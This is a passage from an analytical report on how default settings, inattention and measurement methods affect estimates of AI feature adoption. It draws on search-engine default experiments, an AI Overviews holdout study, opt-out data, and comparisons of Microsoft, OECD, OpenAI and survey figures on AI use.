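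- The switch bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks. They then had to choose between Google and Bing, with no payment.

In the active choice group, 1.2% of Google users chose Bing. Yet 56% of Google users in the study had given the browser's default as a reason for using Google. People can use a product because it was the default and still want it, so a survey that asks why they use it may exaggerate how many would leave if they had to choose.

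In the default change group, 81% of the Google users offered $10 accepted. They were free to go back to Google from the third day, but about 66% of those who accepted were using Bing after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

The researchers asked some of the people who had stayed with Bing why they had done so. Of those who replied, 38% said they wanted to, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort. If the same shares held for all 46 remaining users, about 17 preferred Bing and 19 stayed through inertia. People could give more than one reason, so these groups may overlap, and at least 9 users would have given neither reason.

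Of 100 people, 46 would have appeared in Microsoft's logs as Bing users two months after a two-day promotion. Only one or two of them would probably have chosen Bing if the researchers had asked at the start. But about 17 had come to prefer Bing after using it by default, so not all the others were accidental users.

A comparison between groups supports what people said about inertia. Bing's share, counting people who turned down the money, settled at about 40% in the default change group and 22% in the switch bonus group. The switch bonus group had spent longer with Bing but had to choose again afterwards. The 18-percentage-point gap is 45% of the default change group's Bing share, close to the 42% who blamed forgetfulness or effort. The gap is an imperfect measure of inertia because the two groups received different offers and different numbers of people accepted them.

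The switch bonus group also provides the best evidence of learning. Of the Google users offered $10 to switch to Bing, 58% did, and a third of those kept it when they had to choose without payment. Their rating of Bing's overall quality, relative to Google's, rose by more than half a standard deviation. In the exit survey, 66% of those who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

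Bing users who had spent two weeks with Google were no more likely to choose it than those who had only been required to choose a search engine, probably because they already knew Google well. A default creates new demand only if using the product corrects people's mistaken views of it or gets them used to it.

### When inattention matters

Allcott and colleagues also built a model to separate effort from inattention. In simplified notation, the share of people who leave their browser's default search engine is:

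share who leave = (1 − φ) × S(g − c)

Here φ is the share of people who never think about the setting, and g is how much better the average person thinks the alternative is than the default (negative if they think it is worse). c is the effort of switching, and S(x) is the share of people whose personal preference for the default is weaker than x.

The researchers estimated a switching cost of less than half a cent per two-week period and that 34% of people were persistently inattentive, though the 95% confidence interval for that share was wide, at 20% to 41%. The rest had an 82% chance of considering the choice in any two weeks, so nearly all of them would have done so within two months. A user count that falls after a default change and then levels off may therefore still include many people who don't want the product.

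The same inattention can matter a great deal or hardly at all. In the data behind the model, about 2.6% of Chrome users were on Bing after an active choice. With Google as Chrome's default, inattention costs Bing 34% of those people, or about 0.9 percentage points of market share. If Bing became the default, the same inattention would keep 34% of the other 97.4%, or about 33 percentage points. As an approximation:

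users kept by inattention = share who are inattentive × share who would have chosen otherwise

A forecaster correcting an AI feature's adoption figure for inattention needs to know what share of people are inattentive and how many of them would have chosen the feature anyway. If a third of people are inattentive but most of them would have chosen the feature anyway, the correction will change the total very little.

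The full model, which includes learning, similarly predicts that making Bing the default on every browser would increase its share by 39 percentage points, while a choice screen on Chrome would add 1.3. The Bing default would also leave people worse off by an average of $73 a year, because many would be using a search engine they liked much less. If browsers started people on Bing and asked them to choose later, Google would lose about 15 percentage points and people would be about as well off as before.

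Many people cared little which search engine they used. Offering people $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31%, but offering $25 raised it only to 74%. Large shifts in usage can therefore reflect very small differences in how much people value a product, which matters to anyone using adoption figures to forecast what people would pay.

The participants were paid survey takers, better educated and better off than average, and those who switched had to change the setting by hand. None were searching on phones, where settings may be harder to change. *Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes an experiment that covers phones as well. It assigns people on desktop computers and iPhones to fifteen conditions, including lists of search engines with Google last or missing. Some participants have to keep a new search engine for at least seven days, while others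 can switch back at once, so comparing them should show whether a week's exposure changes what people use later. In one iPhone condition, participants install a small program that makes DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, their default. The paper gives no results because data collection was still under way.

### Choice screens in Europe

European regulators have applied active choice on a far larger scale by requiring companies to ask people which browser or search engine they want. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) estimates that changes to default settings on Android phones cut Google's share of searches by less than 1 percentage point in the European Economic Area, and by more than 10 points in Russia and Turkey.

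The three policies differed in who saw a choice screen. In an earlier version of the paper, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023) explain that the EEA screen appeared only when people set up a new Android device. They estimate that showing it on every Android device would have had an effect of about 3 percentage points. Russia showed its screen to all Android users, who could pick Yandex, a popular local search engine. Turkey had no choice screen but stopped Google from tying phone makers to Google's search engine. Vasquez Duque notes that Huawei then made Yandex the default on its phones there. The Turkish result therefore shows the effect of changing a default, but provides little evidence of what people would choose if asked.

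Vasquez Duque also finds small effects in Europe. The browser choice screen that Microsoft had to show Windows users from 2010 reduced Internet Explorer's share by at most about 2 percentage points. He estimates that the choice screens under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which took effect in March 2024, reduced Google Search's share by less than 1% and Chrome's by less than 2.5%.

Akesson and colleagues report what look like much larger effects of the same law. They compared daily use of the Firefox browser in the 27 EU countries with its use in 43 others. From 15 months after the law took effect, Firefox use was 113% higher on iPhones and iPads than it would have been without the law, and 12% higher on Android. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data, and two of the researchers work there.

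Both sets of findings can be right, because the Firefox percentages are relative to Firefox's small base. If a browser has 1% of the market and its use rises by 113%, it gains only about 1.1 percentage points. Similarly, an AI company that reports a doubling of users may have gained few people if it started with few.

Design probably explains much of the gap between Apple and Android devices. Apple showed the screen to people who already owned a device, and later removed the "Not Now" button. It also put a newly downloaded browser in Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen. Android phones mostly showed the screen during the setup of a new device, and usually left Chrome in its prominent position. The effect on Apple devices grew from about 12% in the first month, so an early measurement would have missed most of it.

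Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* reports that people have picked Firefox six million times on browser choice screens. Akesson and colleagues' figures imply a much smaller gain in daily use, perhaps about one million users. The EU had an average of about 4.8 million daily Firefox users on phones and tablets between 2022 and 2025, and the long-run increase across iOS and Android was about 26%. Some people who picked Firefox were probably using it already, and others may have tried it and left or may not open it every day, so even a count of active choices can overstate regular use.

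### What carries over to AI features

The search evidence applies most directly when an AI product replaces something people already used, as Gemini has been replacing Google Assistant on Android phones. The Bing experiment suggests that some people who dislike the change would switch back within weeks if they could. Those who stayed would be a mix of people who had come to prefer Gemini and people who had never got round to switching back.

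Many other AI features are added alongside existing options. A search default sends each query to either Google or Bing, but an AI answer can appear above the links without replacing them, as in the Washington Post experiment described in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026). People can scroll past the answer, or read it and still use ChatGPT for other questions, so a rise in the number of people counted as using AI answers doesn't mean that a rival has lost users.

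Inattention can also lower some adoption figures and raise others. People who pay no attention to a summary button aren't counted among those who pressed it, but people who pay no attention to AI Overviews still get them and are probably counted in Google's monthly total. The 34% from the Bing experiment therefore can't serve as a standard discount for both figures. The button count may leave out some people who would have liked the feature had they noticed it.

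When people can't turn a feature off, the share who keep it doesn't show whether they want it. Someone who dislikes AI Overviews can filter them out one search at a time or leave Google. Gadget Hacks reports that DuckDuckGo now has an AI search opt-out in its browser settings. In Allcott and colleagues' model, the median Chrome user would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing instead of Google for two weeks. If switching to an AI-free rival is about as unattractive, a typical user who would pay only $1 a fortnight to be rid of Overviews will stay with Google and keep seeing them.

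Taking away a built-in feature's advantage doesn't necessarily send people to its competitors. Google changed how it displays map results in the EU to comply with the Digital Markets Act. *Is Competition Only One Click Away?*, a study of that change, found little evidence that rival map services gained traffic, according to Akesson and colleagues. If Google removed AI Overviews, many searchers might likewise go back to reading links instead of opening a chatbot.

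Experience with an AI feature could also reduce demand for it. Allcott and colleagues assume that people never overestimate a search engine they haven't tried, which fits their data on Bing. But people may well expect too much of an AI feature. If the first few summaries they see contain mistakes, they may learn to ignore the feature, including some who would otherwise have sought it out later. The feature's monthly user total could still keep rising, so a company would have to withhold the feature from some people to detect the drop in demand.

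## Testing whether people want an AI feature they were given

Companies and outside researchers can test demand for a default-on feature in three ways. They can take it away from some users and see what those users miss. They can give some users much more of it and see who leaves. Or they can check who turns it off, if users can, and who would pay to keep it.

The tests can produce different results for the same person. Someone who finds an AI summary slightly handy might not notice if it disappeared, so a researcher who removed it would conclude that they don't care about it. The same person might never bother to turn it off, so a researcher who counted opt-outs would conclude that they want it. They might also abandon the product if every page became a summary, so a researcher who imposed more of it would conclude that they dislike it.

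### Hiding AI Overviews

Google could easily hide AI Overviews from millions of people at random, and has probably done so. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) found a way to do this without Google's help, by building a Chrome extension that removes the Overview from the results page and moves the other results up.

In January 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer that they used for more than answering surveys. Of 3,710 people who started the screening, 1,065 entered the experiment. For two weeks the extension recorded their searches and clicks. It assigned them at random to three groups:

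- 396 people saw Google's results as usual.
- 374 people saw the results without Overviews.
- 295 people got AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, whenever they searched.

The extension also recorded when Google tried to show an Overview to someone whose Overviews were hidden, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of search with and without an Overview.

Agarwal and Sen released a first draft in April 2026 and revised it in June. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports the June figures, which differ only slightly from the April ones. In the table, an outside click is a click on an unpaid link to another website. All the click figures are for searches that triggered an Overview.

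| Measure | April draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Searches analysed | 70,132 | 68,089 |
| Share of searches that triggered an Overview | About 42% | About 41% |
| Outside clicks per search, Overview shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Outside clicks per search, Overview hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no outside click, Overview shown | 72% | 73% |
| Searches with no outside click, Overview hidden | 54% | 54% |
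| Fall in outside clicks due to Overviews | 38% | 39.8% |
| Rise in searches with no outside click due to Overviews | 33% | 34.5% |

According to the June figures, Overviews replaced a visit to a website in about 19 of every 100 searches where they appeared, or roughly one in 13 of all searches. In another 54 of the 100, people would not have clicked on anything even without the Overview, though some of them probably read it. But a few people may have stopped searching because the Overview pushed the links down the page rather than because it answered their question.

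Google has said that Overviews send websites "higher-quality clicks". If Overviews mainly eliminated pointless visits, the extra visits people made without them should have been short. These made up about 40% of the clicks in the group without Overviews, enough to lower its averages noticeably. But the revised paper found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often people pressed the back button, how often they left a site within ten seconds without doing anything, or how long they stayed. As far as the extension could measure, Overviews replaced visits that people would have found worthwhile, though it couldn't see whether people bought anything, which may be closer to what Google has in mind.

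Some details suggest that much of this use happened because Overviews were on by default. In the April draft, hiding an Overview that would have been at the top of the page raised outside clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding one that would have been lower down made no difference. Google chose the positions, so the two kinds of search may have differed in other ways, but this is what one would expect if people use an Overview because it is the first thing they see.

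The difference by age also suggests that Overviews did not mostly serve people who seek out AI. Hiding Overviews added about 0.32 clicks per search among participants over 37 and 0.18 among younger ones, even though older people use ChatGPT much less than young people do. However, hiding them also had a larger effect on people who had said they were comfortable with AI tools, at 0.28 clicks compared with 0.15 for others. Both gaps were only just statistically significant.

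### Whether people missed them

After two weeks, Agarwal and Sen paid the participants and then asked them about Google Search. People with and without Overviews rated it about 4 out of 5 on average for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding things. Over 95% had noticed no change or were unsure whether anything had changed. People without Overviews were no more likely to drop out.

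These results suggest that few people would miss Overviews much, but the survey could easily have failed to detect a small loss. When Agarwal and Sen planned the experiment in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), they chose a sample size that could detect a change in clicks and listed the survey as a secondary outcome. They had also aimed for about 1,500 participants.

Roughly 320 people in each of the two groups stayed for the full two weeks and answered the survey. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, which is typical of a five-point scale, the experiment could reliably detect only drops of about 0.2 points or more. Overviews appeared on about 41% of searches, so if people's ratings reflected all their searches equally, satisfaction with the affected searches could have fallen by nearly half a point without the survey detecting it.

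Memory is another problem. In *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal told the podcast host Seufert that an Overview might make a search slightly more convenient without the person remembering it two weeks later. Participants who saw Google as usual made about 98 searches each in two weeks. If each Overview that replaced a website visit saved 20 seconds, Overviews would have saved each of these participants about two and a half minutes in total.

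This helps explain why Overviews can change clicks so much but satisfaction so little. Someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg can read the answer in an Overview or open a recipe site. If the Overview disappears, they click on a link and are almost as happy. People do rely on Overviews, but for most searches they can easily get a good answer from a link instead.

A forecaster can therefore use the experiment to estimate how many visitors websites lose to Overviews. The experiment is much weaker evidence that people would look for Overviews if Google stopped showing them, and even weaker evidence that they would pay for them.

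Two weeks may also be too short for people without Overviews to learn what they are missing, or for those who have them to get tired of them. The researchers were able to follow some participants for slightly longer. About 60% kept the extension after the payment, and the researchers then swapped the two groups, so that those who had lost Overviews got them back and the others lost them. Sen told Seufert that the results were consistent, and that people clicked on more ordinary links whenever the extension hid Overviews. People who had been seeing Overviews for months went back to clicking on links as soon as the Overviews disappeared.

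One way round the memory problem is to ask people about a search while they are still doing it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, analysed 6,589 searches from a search engine that put a short questionnaire beneath its AI answers. They also explain that records of behaviour can't replace such questions, because someone who spends more than 30 seconds on a website after seeing an AI answer may be looking for something it left out or may be curious to learn more because of it.

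Combining such a questionnaire with a holdout group would make a better test than either alone. The questionnaire would have to ask about the whole search rather than the AI answer, since the holdout group wouldn't see one.

### Whether Overviews make people search more

Google has claimed that AI Overviews increase queries of the types that show them by over 10%. In *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen report that search volume stayed largely unchanged in their experiment.

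The experiment can't rule out Google's claim, though. If Overviews raise the number of such searches by 10%, hiding them should reduce the average participant's 98 searches by about 4. In the April draft, people without Overviews made 5 fewer searches than people with them, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22 fewer to 12 more. The result is also compatible with Overviews having no effect or reducing the number of searches.

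Even the 5 missing searches may have nothing to do with Overviews. The people who lost Overviews had already visited Google about 10% less often than the comparison group in the 20 days before the experiment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Measuring an effect this small would take an experiment with many more people, which Google could run far more easily than anyone else.

### Sending every search to AI Mode

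Many more people dropped out of the group that got AI Mode for every search. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a different one that adds the code "udm=14" to each Google search, which makes Google show plain web links. Agarwal and Sen counted a person as having dropped out at their first search with that code.

Anyone who uninstalled the extension before the two weeks ended lost a bonus payment, so the experiment also unintentionally tested how much people would pay to avoid AI Mode. If the bonus had been $20, for example, someone who left because of AI Mode would have valued getting ordinary search back at more than $20.

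Even the people who stayed until the survey rated their overall satisfaction with AI Mode 1.14 points lower on the five-point scale than people who saw Google as usual, according to PPC Land. Their ratings were 1.15 points lower for the quality of information and 0.87 lower for ease of finding it. The true effect was probably larger, because the people who disliked AI Mode most had the most reason to leave before the survey. These results also show that the survey could detect a big change in people's experience, so losing Overviews probably didn't make it much worse.

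However, the experiment doesn't show that people would dislike AI Mode if they could choose when to use it. In the revised paper, about 18% of searches were attempts to reach a particular site and 12% were attempts to do something, such as buy a product. A person who types the name of their bank wants its login page, and a chatbot only gets in the way. Someone who opens AI Mode themselves can save it for questions that suit it.

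The result matters most for forecasts that assume people who tolerate AI above their search results will also accept AI that replaces those results. It predates Google's July 2026 merger of AI Mode with Overviews, so it may not reflect how people feel about the combined product.

### Pew's browsing records from 2025

Before this experiment, some of the best evidence on how people use Overviews came from browsing records Pew Research Center collected in March 2025. Those records are now mainly of historical interest because only 18% of searches produced an Overview then. That is less than half the share in the 2026 experiment, although the two samples differ.

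People in Pew's data clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. Google dismissed the findings as based on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

Google had a point, because Overviews don't appear on searches at random. They appeared on 8% of searches of one or two words, but on 53% of those with ten words or more. People who type long questions might click less whether or not they see an Overview. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), allowing for the length and form of each search and each person's habits. They found that the odds of a click were still only about half as high when an Overview was present, but they caution that their data can't show cause and effect.

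Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests that the mix of searches matters little. In the April draft, people without Overviews averaged 0.61 outside clicks per search that would have triggered one and 0.66 per other search. Because this gap is small, comparing pages with and without Overviews, as Pew did, would have given a nearly correct estimate of their effect on clicks for these participants.

Exposure was also much more common than deliberate use in Pew's data. About 58% of the panel saw at least one Overview during the month, but Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) found that only 13% visited the website of a chatbot or another generative AI tool. Counting everyone who saw an Overview as an AI user would give more than four times as many users as counting visitors to AI tools.

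The true gap was smaller, because Pew's data covered only web browsers on devices people had registered for the study, leaving out phone apps and probably many work computers. The gap also seems to have narrowed since. In a newer Pew survey, reported by Search Engine Journal, about 60% of American adults said they read AI summaries in search results and 49% said they used chatbots.

### Opting out

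As of June 2026, people still couldn't turn off AI in Google Search. *Google Search is sending users to DuckDuckGo to avoid AI search results* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes an AI Overview that recommended DuckDuckGo in response to searches such as "no AI". DuckDuckGo has a separate "No AI" search page, and the page's popularity gives some indication of how many people dislike Google's approach.

Google announced more AI features for Search at its annual developer conference on May 19, 2026. Engadget's *DuckDuckGo reports a surge in installs* gives DuckDuckGo's figures for the following week. The company's American app installs were 18.1% higher on average for six days in a row, with a peak increase of 30.5% on May 25. On iPhones the average increase was 33%. Visits to its No AI page rose by an average of 22.7%.

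Six days at 18.1% above normal add up to only about one extra day's worth of installs. DuckDuckGo's figures also don't show how many of the new users stayed or whether they stopped using Google.

According to a May 2026 article on the Thai news site Sanook, visits to DuckDuckGo's No AI page on May 28 were more than three times their normal level, and the average since May 19 was about 84% above normal. News coverage of the earlier surge may have caused part of this increase. DuckDuckGo was also promoting a new extension for Chrome and Firefox that makes No AI search the browser's default. The number of people still using that extension after several months would be much better evidence than a week of installs, because it would show how many had made a lasting choice.

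People who leave Google over AI don't necessarily dislike AI. The Next Web points out that DuckDuckGo offers its own optional AI service, Duck.ai, and argues that people who switch object to the lack of choice. Someone who moves to DuckDuckGo and uses Duck.ai every day would drop out of Google's AI Overviews total but would be using AI by choice.

Opt-outs can also badly understate how many people dislike a feature. In Allcott and colleagues' Bing experiment, about a third of people never thought about changing their search engine. Others may not know that they can change a default. Suppose 2% of an AI feature's users turn it off, but only 10% know the switch exists. Then 20% of those who know about the switch use it. If everyone knew about it, probably between 2% and 20% would turn the feature off, since people who dislike a feature are more likely to look for a way to turn it off.

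Adoption figures also depend on what users lose by opting out. In November 2026 Google told schools that they could turn off Gemini, but that turning off its other AI features would mean losing Google Search as well, according to Сизов (2026), in *DuckDuckGo пропонує свої послуги школам на тлі негативної реакції домінування штучного інтелекту*. A school may therefore keep those features on only because it needs a search engine. If Google let schools turn off the AI features and keep Search, the share that did so would be much better evidence of whether schools want the features.

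### Putting a price on a feature

Subscriptions provide some evidence of what people would pay for a chatbot, but Overviews aren't sold separately. A researcher could instead use an extension like Agarwal and Sen's to find out how much people would have to be paid to give up Overviews.

The researcher would ask each participant to name the smallest payment they would accept to go without Overviews for two weeks. A computer would then pick a price at random. If the price was at least as high as the participant's answer, they would receive that amount and lose Overviews. Otherwise they would keep Overviews and receive nothing. Participants would do best to answer honestly. Someone who would accept $2 but asks for $5 would miss a deal they would have liked if the computer picked a price between the two.

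The study should also let people give negative answers, since some would pay to be rid of Overviews. Suppose that of 100 participants, 25 would want $4 to give them up, 60 don't care either way, and 15 would pay $2 to remove them. The average value is 70 cents, but only a quarter of participants value Overviews at all. If all 100 had seen an Overview that month, a count based on exposure would include everyone.

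A study like this could still make sales forecasts too high. People often demand more to give up something they already have, such as a default-on feature, than they would pay to get it. Asking about Overviews also draws attention to a feature whose absence most people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment didn't notice. To estimate how many people would subscribe, a researcher could hide Overviews for a few weeks, then ask participants what they would pay to have them back.

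## Comparing surveys of individuals with usage records

Most forecasters can't run experiments like these and have to rely on surveys and usage records, which can give very different figures for the same country. In Epoch AI's poll of American voters in late 2025, about 57% had used at least one AI tool in the past week (59.8% of men and 54.4% of women). Epoch AI's polling partner, Blue Rose Research, also asked people how often they use AI tools, and 38.9% said at least once or twice a week. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 31.3% of working-age Americans used AI in early 2026.

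A forecast can depend heavily on which adoption figure it starts from. Suppose AI use will eventually level off at 80% of Americans. Most of that growth has already happened if 57% use AI now, but less than half has if the current figure is 31.3%.

### Reconciling the American figures

The first step is to compare figures from the same months. Microsoft's estimate for the second half of 2025, when Epoch AI ran its poll, was 28.3%, about half the poll's 57%.

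| | Epoch AI, past week | Epoch AI, usual frequency | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | About 57% | 38.9% | 28.3% |
| Time | Late 2025 | November 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
| Population | Registered voters | Registered voters | People aged 15 to 64 |
| What counts | Any use of an AI tool in the past week | Using AI tools once or twice a week or more | At least one visit to any of 19 AI services during the period |
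| AI inside other products | Counts if the respondent thinks of it as an AI tool | Counts if the respondent thinks of it as an AI tool | Mostly left out |

Adjusting for age widens the gap between Epoch AI's poll and Microsoft's figure. The poll includes people aged 65 and over, only about 34% of whom had used AI in the past week. If they make up a quarter of registered voters, about 65% of younger voters had used it. Microsoft also appears to count use over at least a month, which should make its figure higher than a weekly one. Registered voters may use AI more than other Americans do, but that could hardly explain a difference this large.

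The choice of products probably explains much more of it. In the poll, 35% of voters had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% had used Gemini. Since about 57% had used some AI tool, at least 22% had used only tools other than ChatGPT. Some of them may have used Gemini on an Android phone or Copilot in their office software, and a few may have counted an AI Overview as Gemini. Microsoft's list has no entry for AI Overviews.

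But even the poll's figure for ChatGPT alone is higher than Microsoft's figure for all 19 services. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI report that 30% of internet users in high-income countries were using ChatGPT weekly by mid-2025. That fits the poll much better than Microsoft's estimate, which should be higher than OpenAI's because it covers a longer period and many more services. Some people have two ChatGPT accounts, which could inflate OpenAI's figure, and the United States may not be typical of high-income countries, but Microsoft's American figure is still probably too low.

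The 18-point gap between the two survey questions also needs explaining. Someone who uses AI twice a month counts toward the 57% if they used it in the past week, but never toward the 38.9%. If such people use AI at random times, about 39% of them will have used it in any given week. To account for the whole gap, they would have to make up about 46% of voters, leaving only 15% who use AI less often or never, which seems too few. Asking about services by name may also have reminded people of products they don't normally think of as AI tools.

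The sources agree more closely on growth. Blue Rose's frequency question showed a rise of 2.4 percentage points between early summer and November 2025, which Epoch AI described as essentially flat. Microsoft's American figure rose by 2 points between the first and second halves of that year. It has since risen faster, reaching 33.0% in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

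### How Microsoft turns Windows records into a national figure

Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how Microsoft calculates what it calls AI User Share. In outline:

AI User Share = share of Windows users who visit a listed AI service × share of people with a desktop device × mobile factor

For the first term, Microsoft uses diagnostic data from Windows computers and tablets to see who visited ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or one of 15 other services. The list includes Meta.ai, Meta's separate AI website, but not the assistant inside WhatsApp. It also includes Copilot, but the list doesn't show whether opening Copilot from within Windows or Word counts. If it does, the estimate includes some use caused by default settings.

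Microsoft counts someone as an AI user after a single visit. It excludes people with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity in a month, but Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) points out that this threshold applies to all their activity on the device, not to time spent with AI. People who use their computers enough to meet the threshold are therefore counted even if they hardly use AI.

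This filter can raise the estimate. Suppose 80 of 100 Windows users pass the threshold and 28 of them visit an AI service, while only 2 of the other 20 do. The true share is 30%, but Microsoft would calculate 35% and apply it to everyone with a computer. But some of the 20 may do most of their browsing on another device and use AI there.

Windows users can also refuse to send diagnostic data. Where the share who agree is below the world average, Microsoft blends the country's figure with the global one:

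adjusted share = (a / A) × country's share + (1 − a / A) × global share

Here a is the proportion of the country's users who send data, and A is the global average. If A is 50% but only 10% of a country's users send data, the country's own records get a weight of one fifth. If 50% of those users visit AI services, compared with 30% worldwide, the adjusted figure is 34%. Misra and colleagues say that very low rates of sharing are a particular problem in parts of Europe, so some differences between European countries may be larger than Microsoft's figures show.

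For countries with very little data, Microsoft substitutes a regional average. Eight East African countries have the same figure, 6.37%, so they amount to one observation rather than eight. The substitution can also inflate estimates of AI use among internet users. Misra and colleagues divide each country's AI users by its internet users, which gives 55% for Burundi and 45% for France. Burundi's figure is high because few people there are online, so the regional average is divided by a small number.

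#### Computers and phones

The second term in the formula is a rescaled estimate of desktop devices per working-age person, not the share of people who own a computer. Microsoft rescales the estimates so that the country with the lowest figure gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. A country's estimated AI use can therefore change because computer ownership changed elsewhere.

Phones add more uncertainty, because Microsoft mainly observes desktop use. It estimates mobile AI use from each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, which assumes that people split their AI use between devices the same way they split their other browsing. If people moved from ChatGPT's website to its phone app while their other browsing stayed the same, Microsoft's estimate could fall even if their AI use had not.

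Microsoft then has to avoid counting people twice. Suppose it estimates that 18% of a population use AI on computers and 18% use it on phones. It assumes that the two groups are statistically independent:

18% + 18% − (18% × 18%) = 32.8%

Someone who uses ChatGPT at a desk is more likely than other people to have it on their phone. If half the computer users also used AI on phones, the overlap would be 9% of the population and the total would be 27%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge this and expect a slight overestimate, but in this example the error is almost 6 percentage points.

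Usage records can differ from each other as much as they differ from surveys. Microsoft's figure for the United States in the first half of 2025 was 26.3%, about twice the 13% of adults in Pew Research Center's browsing panel who visited AI tools in March. Pew's panel left out phone apps and included older people, which would both lower its figure.

#### What the estimates can still show

Microsoft's data are better at showing where AI use is high and when it changes. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates AI use at 32.9% in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones. It also finds high use in counties with many people aged 18 to 24, which fits surveys by Pew and Gallup. But this agreement doesn't confirm the overall level, because the paper scales its county estimates to match Microsoft's national figure.

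After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot's latest model in January 2025, Microsoft's three-month average for AI use in China rose from 8% to 20%, while the American figure stayed around 25%. An annual survey could have missed the timing of that rise. China's level of use is much less certain than the timing, since Microsoft has limited data from parts of the country. The main table in the same paper puts China at 15.4%, probably because it averages over months before and after the release.

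### Web traffic and OpenAI's records

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has developed a measure that doesn't depend on Windows. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* divides Similarweb's estimates of how many different people in a country visit the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites each month by the country's population. Across the members of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of countries that works with the OECD, the average share rose from roughly 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026.

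The researchers left out other chatbots because nearly everyone who visits one also visits ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They also left out embedded AI and the use of models through other software, so their measure doesn't count everyone who uses AI in some form. It may also miss people who use only the phone apps, because it counts website visitors.

A forecaster can draw a very different diffusion curve from the OECD's figures than from Microsoft's. In Singapore, the OECD measure rose from 36% to 63% during 2025. Microsoft's estimates were 58.6% for the first half of 2025, 60.9% for the second half and 63.4% for the first quarter of 2026. A forecaster using the OECD series would place Singapore in the steep middle of the curve, while one using Microsoft's might conclude that adoption there was approaching its ceiling.

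Even the agreement at about 63% is partly a coincidence, because the OECD divides by the whole population, including children and retired people, while Microsoft divides by people aged 15 to 64. If that age group makes up 70% of Singapore's population and includes all the chatbot users, the OECD's 63% corresponds to 90% of working-age people. Similarweb may have overestimated the later visitors or missed many of the earlier ones, or Microsoft may have overestimated early use. A survey that asked the same question in both years would help show which explanation is right.

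OpenAI can observe ChatGPT use directly. OpenAI (2026) describes Signals, a public collection of statistics on who uses ChatGPT, where, and for what. Signals covers accounts that individuals manage, not those employers provide, and leaves out people who give their age as under 18 and anyone who has opted out of having OpenAI train models on their data. If people in some countries opt out more often, Signals will understate use there. OpenAI also adds small random errors to the statistics to protect privacy, though these should matter little for large groups.

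OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses the unusually clear definition of a user in Signals, which is an adult who sent a message in the seven days before the start of each month. But it charts the number of users only relative to July 2023, so the especially fast growth it reports in Africa and Asia may partly reflect small starting numbers.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) ranks countries by messages per resident. Suppose 10% of people in one country send 30 messages a week each, and 20% of people in another send 10 each. The first country ranks higher, with 3 messages per resident against 2, even though half as large a share of its people use ChatGPT. A country can also rise in the ranking without adding users, because people send about 50% more messages a day six months after joining ChatGPT than when they started.

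Counting messages instead of people also changes which uses of AI appear most common. In Epoch AI's poll, 58% of AI users said they had used it to look up information in the past week, far more than for any other purpose. In OpenAI's records, practical guidance accounts for more messages than seeking information does. Epoch AI suggests this is because people who want guidance ask more follow-up questions. Both findings can be correct, but an estimate of computing costs should count messages, while a forecast of how many people might replace a search engine with AI should count people.

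### Why people misreport their AI use

Surveys can cover all the devices and products a person uses, but they miss any use of AI that the person forgets or doesn't recognise. *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025), a study of computing students, warns that their answers may be inaccurate because of poor memory, uncertainty about what counts as "using GenAI", and a wish to give a socially acceptable answer. Students may play down their use of AI for homework. Employees whose managers want them to use AI have a reason to exaggerate their use, as does anyone who wants to seem up to date.

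*Beyond Training* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot in the workplace, suggests that some employees use it effectively without realising it, while others overestimate how much they use it. The study relies on employees' own accounts and calls for comparing them with usage logs.

Gallup's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* (2025) found that nearly all the American adults surveyed had recently used at least one of six common kinds of product with AI features, such as navigation apps and streaming services, but nearly two-thirds didn't realise they were using AI. Most of these products relied on older forms of AI to plan routes or recommend films. The finding therefore shows how poorly people recognise embedded AI, but it doesn't justify counting those who failed to recognise it as generative AI users.

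Errors in the two directions don't necessarily cancel out. If u is the true share of users, m the share of users who wrongly say no, and f the share of non-users who wrongly say yes, then:

reported share = u × (1 − m) + (1 − u) × f

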